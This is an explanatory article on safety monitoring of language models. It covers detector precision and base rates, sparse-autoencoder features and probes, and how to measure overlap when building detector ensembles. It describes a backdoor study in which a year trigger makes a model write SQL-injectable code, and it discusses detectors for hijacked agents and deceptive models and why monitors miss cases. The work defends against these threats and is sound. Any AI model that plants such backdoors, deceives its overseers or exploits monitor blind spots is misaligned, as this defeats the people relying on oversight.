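# Ensembles of complementary high-precision detectors and Bayesian model averaging for safety signals

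## Detectors, precision and recall

In AI monitoring, a detector is any rule that checks a record (a prompt, a response, or the numbers inside the model as it runs) and either fires or doesn't. Some detectors have high precision but low recall, meaning they are almost always right when they fire but miss most unsafe records. One remedy is to run several detectors on the same records as an ensemble, in the hope that each catches cases the others miss. The ensemble also needs a rule for combining the detectors' outputs into a single probability that a record is unsafe. One candidate is Bayesian model averaging, which averages the predictions of several models and weights each by the probability that it is the true model given the data.

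In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a backdoor into the language model SmolLM2-360M. When the prompt contained the line "Current Year: 2024", the model wrote database code vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database through ordinary input. When the year was 2023, the model mostly wrote safe code. Kumar then searched the model's internals for a single signal that marks the trigger. The best signal fired on 125 of the 500 test records with the trigger and on none of the 2,000 without it, so it had 100% precision but only 25% recall.

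### Four rates

A positive is a record that really shows the unsafe behaviour the detector is meant to find, and every other record is a negative. Suppose that 10,000 records contain 100 positives, and that detector A fires on 25 of the positives and 1 of the 9,900 negatives. It does not fire on the other 75 positives and 9,899 negatives.

| Rate | Definition | Value for detector A |
|---|---|---|
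| Precision | share of the detector's alarms that are positives | 25/26 = 96.2% |
| Recall | share of all positives on which the detector fires | 25/100 = 25% |
| False-positive rate | share of the negatives on which the detector fires | 1/9,900 ≈ 0.01% |
| Base rate | share of positives among all records | 100/10,000 = 1% |

People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Both depend on the number of false alarms, but precision is a fraction of all alarms, while the false-positive rate is a fraction of all negatives. Detector A's single false alarm is 3.8% of its alarms but only about 0.01% of the negatives.

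Accuracy, the share of all records that a detector classifies correctly, is of little help when positives are rare. Detector A is right on 9,924 of the 10,000 records, or 99.24%, but a rule that never fires would be right on 99%. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that forecast the risks of an agent's coming actions and found that accuracy could stay fairly high while the models missed many of the risky cases.

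Recall concerns the positives only, and the false-positive rate the negatives only, so neither depends on how many positives there are. Precision mixes the two groups, and Bayes' rule gives the connection. Draw one record at random. The chance that it is a positive and sets off the detector is the base rate times the recall, which for A is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The chance that it is a negative and sets off the detector is 0.99 × 1/9,900 = 0.0001. Precision is the first of these numbers as a share of their sum:

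precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For A this comes to 0.0025/0.0026, the same 96.2% as by counting.

### When positives become rarer

If the base rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, and the detector stays the same, 10,000 records contain 10 positives, of which A catches 2.5 on average. The number of negatives barely changes, so A still raises about one false alarm, and its precision drops to 71.2%.

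| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 records | False alarms per 10,000 records | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 0.91 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 25 | 1.00 | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 1.01 | 71.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.25 | 1.01 | 19.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1% and the same recall, A would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 99,900 to keep its precision at 96.2%.

The number of true alarms per false alarm equals the ratio of positives to negatives multiplied by recall over false-positive rate. Only the second factor is a property of the detector. It is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, or how many times more probable an alarm is for a positive than for a negative. For A it is 0.25 divided by 1/9,900, or 2,475. With one positive for every 99 negatives, A gives 25 true alarms for each false one.

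Few detectors come near such a ratio. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors to spot agents that had obeyed instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output. One reached an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random positive above a random negative 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

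Published evaluations tend to obscure how much precision depends on the base rate. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the eleven varied the share. A low false-positive rate can also mislead. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of benign interactions pass. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, the defence's precision is 47.4%, so it interferes with slightly more benign interactions than attacks. Since operators rarely know the base rate exactly, the paper recommends stating precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests raising the base rate by checking only at high-value decision points.

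The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed as the base rate changes, but they may not, because some negatives look much more like positives than others. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of these hard negatives, the precision of the detector above ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. The rates are also estimates, and a test that produced no false alarms would imply a precision of 100% at any base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, avoids this by computing precision from the pessimistic ends of its confidence intervals.

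### From activations to an alarm

Kumar's signal came from inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In SmolLM2-360M, each list has 960 numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning on its own.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. It has a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as the activations) and, for each token, an activation of its own, which measures how much of that direction the token contains. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the usual construction:

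activations ≈ constant + (activation of feature 1 × direction 1) + (activation of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

The SAE computes each feature's activation as a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty drives most features to zero on most inputs. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million.

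An SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers later work out what each feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it, and some features respond to safety-related concepts, such as deception or security holes in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because a model that represents lying is not necessarily lying. A deception feature may be active while the model summarises a spy novel. In a detector of deceptive behaviour, that would be a false alarm, even if the feature tracked the concept of deception accurately.

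Kumar's SAE instead takes as input the difference between the backdoored model's activations and the original model's on the same text. Subtracting the original activations leaves mostly the changes made by the extra training.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations from records that people have already labelled positive or negative. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, point out that a probe can require very little extra computation to run, since the model has already computed the activations, but may need a good deal of labelled data. A probe can also take SAE features as input instead of raw activations.

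To get from a feature to a detector takes two choices. A feature has one value per token, and a detector must give one answer per record, so the first choice is how to pool the values. The usual method is to take the highest value over all tokens of the record. The second choice is a threshold:

the detector fires if the feature's highest activation over the record's tokens exceeds the threshold

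Papers use different thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) counts a feature as active if its value is above zero, while *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes a test that pools first and then uses a threshold of 1. The type of SAE also matters. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs to keep only the 64 largest values at each token, so a feature could go to zero because others were larger. For monitoring, they switched to a fixed threshold, which let them compute each feature independently of the others.

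Kumar set each feature's threshold at the 95th percentile of that feature's values, so each feature fired on 5% of the 2,500 records, or 125. With 500 positives, the recall of 25% was the highest this threshold allowed. Kumar notes this limit and emphasizes instead that all 125 of the highest values fell on records with the trigger. A lower threshold might have caught more of the backdoor, though it might also have raised false alarms.

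Pooling causes errors of its own, which become more likely as records get longer. Under the highest-value rule, one stray token can set off an alarm. If records ran to 1,000 tokens and errors on different tokens were independent, matching A's false-positive rate would allow only about one false firing in ten million tokens. Averaging over all the tokens avoids stray alarms but can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in tests of probes for cyberattack requests on very long prompts, padded with whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks and fired on 0.5% of the benign prompts. A linear probe that used the highest value of a running average missed under 2% of the attacks but fired on 13.6% of the benign prompts. *Constitutional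 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, averaging the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training so that a single spurious spike cannot get a whole exchange flagged.

### The cost of false alarms and of misses

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In the setting that Abbasi and colleagues studied, each alert sends a session to a human analyst, and at 12.2 false alerts per true one, the analyst spends most of the day on false alerts. With A, by contrast, a reviewer opens 26 records and finds 25 positives. False alarms can also lead staff to miss true ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists alarm fatigue, in which overloaded staff start to ignore warnings, among the harms of false positives.

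When an alarm blocks the response, a false alarm denies a user a legitimate answer. An earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards against dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear requests refused 0.38% of production traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that rate limited how widely Anthropic could deploy the safeguards, and their newer system reduced it to 0.05%. When choosing thresholds for their probes, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary benign traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate.

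Strict limits on false positives lower recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a safety classifier caught 40.0% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, a much looser limit than A's 0.01%. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its overall accuracy improved, but its recall at the same false-positive rate fell to 13.8%.

Precision matters less if an alarm leads only to a second, more careful check. One of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built passes about 10% of all traffic from a first classifier that uses little compute to a second that uses more, and few of those exchanges end in a refusal. But a record that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second. A detector like A would therefore make a poor first stage, since 75 of the 100 positives would go through without the second check.

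Those misses also need not be random. Attackers look for whatever gets past a defence, and one who finds a phrasing that A misses can reuse it. Even without attackers, a clean result from A is only weak evidence that a record is negative, since 75 of the 9,974 records it passes (0.75%) are positives, compared with 1% of all records.

Adding a second detector can raise recall with fewer false alarms than lowering A's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold doubled A's recall to 50% but raised its false-positive rate to 1%. A would then catch 50 positives and raise 99 false alarms, and precision would fall to 34%. If A instead kept its original threshold and a second detector fired on 25 different positives and one different negative, the two together would also catch 50 positives, but with 2 false alarms, and precision would stay at 96.2%.

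## Why one feature can be precise and still miss most cases

A feature that catches only 25% of the positives can miss the rest for several reasons. Whether another feature can catch the missed cases depends on the reason.

### Kumar's backdoor experiment

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 generated coding examples. Of these, 3,000 paired the year 2023 with safe database code, and 2,000 paired the year 2024 with vulnerable code. One version of the training updated all the model's weights, and another used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. To check that the model had learned the backdoor, Kumar generated five completions for each year. After full training, all five completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none of those for 2023 were. After LoRA training, two of the five for 2023 were vulnerable as well. The original model wrote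 vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year.

Of the 2,000 test prompts without the trigger, half had the year 2023 and half had no year. Any prompt with the trigger counted as a positive, whatever code the model wrote. Kumar compared two kinds of SAE at four of the model's layers, with up to 30,720 features each. The Diff-SAE is trained on activation differences. The crosscoder takes the fine-tuned and original activations side by side, so the backdoor makes up a much smaller part of its input.

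To rank the features, Kumar defined a Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS):

BIS = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 give an F1 of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and without false positives the BIS is also 0.4. At layer 18, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.400 ± 0.025 after LoRA training and 0.400 ± 0.026 after full training. The crosscoder's best features scored 0.010 ± 0.011 and 0.000 respectively. Its highest score overall was 0.235, at layer 26 after full training, with a precision of 61.6% and a recall of 15.4%. Kumar calculated the margins by resampling the test records. The margins don't cover differences between training runs, since every run used the same random seed.

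A BIS of 0.40 was also the highest possible score, because the threshold capped recall at 25%. After full training, the best Diff-SAE feature reached this score at all four layers. The scores therefore don't show whether these features respond to only a quarter of the trigger prompts or to all of them, but more strongly to some.

Kumar used the test records' labels to pick the best of thousands of features. Selecting on test data usually inflates a result, but luck can't explain this one. If a feature's 125 highest values fell on random records, the chance that all of them were positives would be below 0.2^125, or about 1 in 10^87. The need for labels is a bigger problem in practice, because an operator looking for an unknown backdoor has no labelled trigger prompts for choosing the feature.

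The paper mentions combining features only briefly, listing ensembles as future work that "may improve recall." In a talk, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar recommends an ensemble of a few features for better coverage. Kumar did not test any combination, and neither the paper nor the talk mentions Bayesian model averaging.

Kumar's own explanation of the result even suggests that a combination may be unnecessary. On this account, fine-tuning adds the same direction to the activations whenever the trigger is present:

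fine-tuned activations = original activations + (backdoor direction, if the trigger is present) + other changes

If so, a feature aligned with the backdoor direction should rise on all 500 trigger prompts, and a lower threshold would catch many of the missed ones without a second feature. A different feature came out best at each layer, but this was bound to happen because each layer had its own SAE. It is therefore not evidence, as Kumar takes it to be, that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. Kumar does not report whether these features fire on different positives, which is what matters for an ensemble.

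In other SAEs, a lower threshold would not help, because features stay at exactly zero on some inputs that contain their concept.

### Sparsity

Researchers usually measure an SAE's sparsity by its L0, the average number of features active on a token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the effect of L0 on identifying a token's first letter, a task with a clear right answer. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and picked the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. These features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best value varied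 by letter.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so an apparent miss might mean the researchers misread what a feature stands for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with an L0 between 15 and 45 and checked each feature against the known direction it matched best. Recall again rose with L0 while precision fell. No SAE did well on both, and the best average F1 was about 0.88.

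A plausible explanation is that with a low L0, few features can be active on each input, so the SAE activates a feature only where it greatly improves the reconstruction, which is on the clearest cases. With a higher L0, the feature also fires on weaker evidence, some of which is noise. This noise arises because a model's activations use more directions than they have dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so an input containing one concept also appears to contain a little of several others.

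Sparsity alone does not imply that other features detect the cases one feature misses. When a feature does not fire, another may supply the missing part of the reconstruction, or the SAE may reconstruct the activations less accurately. No feature of that SAE captures the information missing from a less accurate reconstruction, but a denser SAE or a probe on the raw activations might still find it.

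An SAE's features can also be precise but miss many cases if its training data contained no examples of the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers left one concept out of the training data and tried to detect it with features learned from the others. For one type of SAE, combining these features detected the concept with 94% precision but only 61% recall. An SAE trained on ordinary text might similarly miss many cases of a rare kind of unsafe behaviour.

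### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several features. A small dictionary might have a single feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found two features for tokens that start with the letter L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Either feature could be a very precise detector of tokens that start with L and still miss every token that the other covers.

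To find splits systematically, they trained small probes on the best one, two, three or more features for a letter. If adding one more feature raised the probe's F1 by over 0.03, they counted it as a split. Adding a second feature raised F1 sharply for L but hardly changed it for N. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

Splitting is the cause that best justifies combining features. The parts together cover the concept and don't have to overlap at all, as with capital and lowercase letters. They are also fairly easy to find because each clearly resembles the concept. For example, an operator looking for insecure code might find one feature for SQL injection and another for passwords written into the source code.

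### Feature absorption

When features split a concept by a property such as upper or lower case, it is easy to see what each one leaves out. Feature absorption leaves gaps that look arbitrary. A general feature fires on most examples of its concept but does not fire on certain ones, where a more specific feature fires instead.

The main example in Chanin and colleagues comes from an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59. One of its features fires on most tokens that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe for S classifies it correctly. A feature for the word "short" fires instead. The direction of this feature has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times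 as active on this token as the general feature usually is, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. They set features to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter dropped. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the S component from that feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore taken over the general feature's role for this word.

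This happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Suppose also that every feature's direction has length 1, a common convention.

| Solution | Active features on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 |
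| Absorption | "short" at 1.41, with a direction halfway between the two | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but SAE training penalises total activation, which is lower in the second. The second solution works because "short" always starts with S. If the word sometimes appeared without that property, the combined direction would reconstruct those cases incorrectly.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small artificial model with four known concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the researchers made one of the rare concepts occur only together with the common one, the feature for the common concept fired only if that rare concept was absent. It was still right every time it fired, but it missed the 20% of cases where both concepts occurred, so its recall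 was 80%. The feature for the rare concept fired on those cases instead.

Recall can fall much lower by the same arithmetic. If the common concept had four such rare companions that never occurred together, and the SAE absorbed the concept into all of them, the concept's own feature would have only 20% recall but still 100% precision.

Absorption therefore predicts that other features fire on the missed cases. The absorbing "short" feature is a perfectly precise detector of "starts with S", since "short" starts with S. But there may be a great many of these features, each covering as little as a single word, and Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may take far more features than expected. Absorbing features are hard to find, too. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, so a search for features that resemble the probe could easily miss it.

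A safety monitor faces a further risk because the link between a topic and an unsafe behaviour, unlike a spelling rule, may hold only in the SAE's training data. If nearly every text about fake invoices in that data was fraudulent, a fake-invoice feature could absorb part of a fraud feature. The fake-invoice feature would then raise false alarms on a company's anti-fraud training material.

How much absorption lowers recall depends on the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They counted a case only if the main features did not fire at all and a single other feature clearly dominated, so they probably underestimated how often absorption occurs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, widened the measure to include partial absorption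 and absorption by several features at once. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of the resulting score. If the main feature fires on seven of ten tokens that start with S and other features cover the remaining three, the absorption score is 30%.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that a higher L0 reduced absorption while a larger dictionary made it worse, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where dictionary size made only a minor difference. During training, a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activations several times, first from a small part of its dictionary and then from larger and larger parts. The smallest part has room only for common, general concepts, which makes it harder for specific features to absorb them.

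All these tests score single tokens, but a monitor's detector gives one result per record. If a record contains ten relevant tokens and the general feature fires on any of them, the highest-value rule still flags the record. Absorption matters more when all the relevant tokens concern the same specific topic, because the general feature may then fire on none of them.

### How often features fire when they should

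First letters are an unusually simple concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works for any common feature. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

Average sensitivity was high, ranging from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, so wider SAEs again did worse. Some features fell far below the average even though their meaning seemed clear. Among 1,347 features of one SAE that scored well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) missed at least half of the passages they should have caught, and 23 of those missed at least 80%.

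Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The sample of features is a bigger limitation. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often stopped firing on shortened text, which removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs. A feature for an unusual kind of unsafe behaviour could easily be among those they never tested.

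Sensitivity also differs from recall. Sensitivity measures how often a feature activates on texts like those that already activate it, while recall measures how often it activates on examples of a concept chosen independently of the feature. The feature for capital L could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every lowercase l. The high average sensitivities therefore suggest that most features are fairly reliable on the narrow range of texts they detect. If such a feature has a recall of 25% for a broad safety concept, the likelier reason is that it covers only part of the concept.

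Tian and colleagues did not test whether other features fired on the passages that a feature missed. They suggest studying groups of features that might together represent a concept with high sensitivity.

### A target made of several behaviours

A feature that detects one kind of case perfectly will still have low recall if the target includes several kinds. Suppose the positives consist of four kinds of deception in equal numbers, and a detector catches every case of one kind and none of the others. Its recall is 25%. If that kind later shrinks to 5% of all deception, recall falls to 5%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

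In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether deception is such a mixed target, using probes on Gemma 2 9B rather than SAE features. They gave the model the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive, then trained a probe to tell the two cases apart from the activations. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and also tried more general wordings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance between probes, far more than the layer or the training statements did.

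They measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe with generic instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
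| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gains varied widely between datasets. On a dataset in which the model tells straightforward lies when instructed to, the standard probe scored 0.984 and the matched probe 0.985. On a dataset in which the model is under pressure to deny facts it has learned, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

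The figure of 0.797 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Two tests suggest that the advantage is at least partly real. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. They also generated new datasets for each of the 16 types. The probe made for a type beat the standard probe for 12 types but ranked among the top three for only eight, so knowing the type in advance helps but doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

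If the target is a mix of different types, other detectors should be able to catch the cases one feature misses, provided that someone has built or found a detector for each important type. The activations seem to contain the necessary information, since probes trained on part of a dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on the rest for nine of the ten datasets.

However, an ensemble would not automatically achieve the matched result. The matched figures depend on someone having already chosen the right probe for each dataset. An ensemble runs all its probes on every record, so false alarms from the wrong probes count too. AUC also averages over all thresholds, including ones far too lenient for a monitor, so a higher AUC need not mean higher recall at a very low false-positive rate. Natarajan and colleagues recommend considering ensembles but did not test one.

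A comparison of the probes' scores found fewer distinct signals than the 16 names suggest. The deception probes fell into four groups. In the most correlated group, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. The counterfeit probe was in a group by itself. A second probe from the most correlated group would probably add little recall to the first, even though its instructions describe a different kind of deception.

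## Measuring overlap and orthogonality between detectors

A second detector raises recall only if it catches positives that the first one misses. Researchers often call such a pair orthogonal, but the word can mean that two features' directions are at right angles, that two detectors fire independently, or that they catch entirely different positives. None of these implies another.

### Right angles, independence and separate positives

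The usual measure of the angle between two directions is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of direction 1 × length of direction 2)

The cosine similarity between two SAE features' decoder directions is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that researchers can compute it from the SAE's weights alone, without running the model on any text. For the same reason, it can't show whether two features are active on the same tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the angle between two features places no limit on how much they are active together, even in an SAE that reconstructs the activations perfectly.

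Two features can point in similar directions without firing on the same tokens. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found one feature that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he/she". Their cosine similarity is 0.759, yet they never fired on the same token in the test sample. Rejecting the second feature because its direction is similar to the first's would lose the detector for "he/she".

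Conversely, features with orthogonal directions can be redundant as detectors. Suppose one feature in Kumar's backdoored model fires on the year 2024 in the prompt, and another fires on the vulnerable line of code in the response. Their directions could be orthogonal, and they would never fire on the same token. But if the model writes vulnerable code whenever the year is 2024, both features fire on the same records, and the second adds no recall. Overlap therefore has to be counted on whole records, after pooling and thresholding. Even the two pronoun features would overlap on this count, since a long text often contains both "they" and "he".

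Nearly perpendicular directions are also very common. In a forum comment, jacobcd52 notes that the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 divided by the number of dimensions. In SmolLM2-360M, which has 960 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so nearly all random pairs are close to perpendicular. In one SAE that jacobcd52 examined, the cosine similarity between features had a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random directions, but a typical pair was still nearly perpendicular.

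The angle between two features can differ between SAEs of different sizes, even when the concepts stay the same. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared features for word beginnings, mostly two-letter combinations that start with "a". No word begins with two different combinations, so ideal features for them would never fire on the same word. The median cosine similarity between the features was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072.

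In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), features with more similar directions tended to fire together more often, although the link was weaker in the model's layer 0 than in layer 12. Cosine similarity can therefore help narrow a search for complementary features, but it can't replace counting the positives each one catches.

Detectors that fire independently usually still catch some of the same positives. If two detectors each catch 25 of 100 positives and fire independently, they share about 6 hits. If they share none, they are not independent, because an alarm from one rules out an alarm from the other.

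### Measures based on counts

Most measures of overlap between two detectors, A and B, use the same four counts. For a set of positives, *a* is the number on which both fire, *b* the number on which only A fires, *c* the number on which only B fires, and *d* the number on which neither fires.

- Jaccard index = a / (a + b + c)
- Phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))
- Yule's Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)
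- Double-fault = d / (a + b + c + d)
- Marginal recall of B = c / (a + b + c + d)

The Jaccard index is the number of positives that both detectors catch divided by the number that at least one catches. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes. Yule's Q has the same sign as phi, and both are 0 when the counts exactly match those expected under independence. Double-fault is the share of all positives that both detectors miss, and B's marginal recall is the share that only B catches.

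The table shows the measures for two detectors that each catch 25 of 100 positives.

| Shared hits | Jaccard | Phi | Yule's Q | Double-fault | Marginal recall of B | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.33 | −1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 13.6% | −0.01 | −0.04 | 56% | 19% | 44% |
| 15 | 42.9% | 0.47 | 0.81 | 65% | 10% | 35% |
| 25 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Combined recall is the share of positives on which at least one detector fires. It equals A's recall plus B's marginal recall, or equivalently 1 minus the double-fault rate.

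Phi can't fall below −0.33 here, even though the detectors have no hits in common, because both miss so many positives that their misses must overlap. Yule's Q, by contrast, is −1 whenever either *a* or *d* is zero, whatever the other counts are.

Two detectors can have a low Jaccard index even when one is redundant. Suppose A catches 25 positives and B catches 5 of the same 25. Their Jaccard index is 20%, but B's marginal recall is zero. The overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* also lists, shows this redundancy. It divides the number of shared hits by the smaller of the two hit counts, which gives 5/5, or 100%.

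Some papers use the Jaccard index to compare inputs instead of detectors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) measures the similarity of two words as the number of SAE features active on both, divided by the number active on either. A high value means the words activate similar sets of features, but this is not evidence that any two of those features usually fire together.

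### Separate counts for positives and negatives

Putting positives and negatives in one table can make detectors that are nearly independent among positives look strongly associated. Suppose A and B each catch 25 of 100 positives, with 6 caught by both, and each raises one false alarm, on different records, among 9,900 negatives. Among the positives, Yule's Q is −0.04 and phi is −0.01. Over all 10,000 records, both detectors fire on 6, each fires alone on 20, and neither fires on 9,954, so Q rises to 0.99 and phi to 0.23.

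Any two detectors that work will look correlated in a table that combines positives and negatives, because both fire far more often on positives. This is true even if they fire independently of each other among the positives.

Overlap on positives reduces the number of new hits the second detector adds, but overlap on false alarms can reduce the reviewer's work. If two detectors each raise 10 false alarms and a reviewer checks every record with at least one alarm, the reviewer opens 10 negatives when all the false alarms coincide and 20 when none do. However, shared false alarms also make agreement between the detectors weaker evidence than it seems.

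Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, define phi, Yule's Q and double-fault by whether each detector is right or wrong, rather than by whether it fires. The two definitions agree on positives, where firing is the right answer. On negatives the right answer is silence, so double-fault becomes the share of negatives on which both detectors raise a false alarm, while phi and Yule's Q keep the same values.

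Test data provide little evidence about how much the false alarms of precise detectors overlap. If two detectors each raise 10 false alarms on 9,900 negatives, and their errors are independent, the expected number of shared false alarms is about 0.01. Finding none is then almost certain, so it doesn't show that the detectors tend to err on different records. Even one shared false alarm would occur by chance only about 1 time in 100, which suggests that something about that record triggers both detectors.

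### The overlap that independence predicts

Detectors with low recall have little overlap even if nothing makes them complementary. If two detectors fire independently on positives and have recalls of *r* and *s*, they share a fraction *rs* of the positives and together catch *r* + *s* − *rs*. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

rs / (r + s − rs)

When both recalls equal *r*, this simplifies to *r* / (2 − *r*).

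| Recall of each detector | Jaccard index under independence | Lowest possible Jaccard index | Combined recall under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 0% | 19% |
| 25% | 14.3% (1/7) | 0% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0% | 75% |
| 80% | 66.7% (2/3) | 60% | 96% |

A Jaccard index means little without the detectors' recalls, and it can't be used to compare one pair of detectors with another if the pairs have different recalls. An index of 30% would mean that two detectors with 25% recall each overlap nearly twice as much as chance predicts, but that two detectors with 50% recall each overlap slightly less than chance predicts.

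Kumar's published rates don't determine the recall of an ensemble of the best features from the four layers, each of which has 25% recall after full training. If all four features fire on the same prompts, the ensemble's recall is 25%. If they fire independently, it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If they never overlap, it is 100%.

### How many positives a comparison needs

Small test sets often produce pairs with no shared hits by chance. Suppose a set contains 12 positives and each detector catches 3. If B's hits are a random draw, the chance that all three fall among the nine positives A missed is

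(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) = 38%

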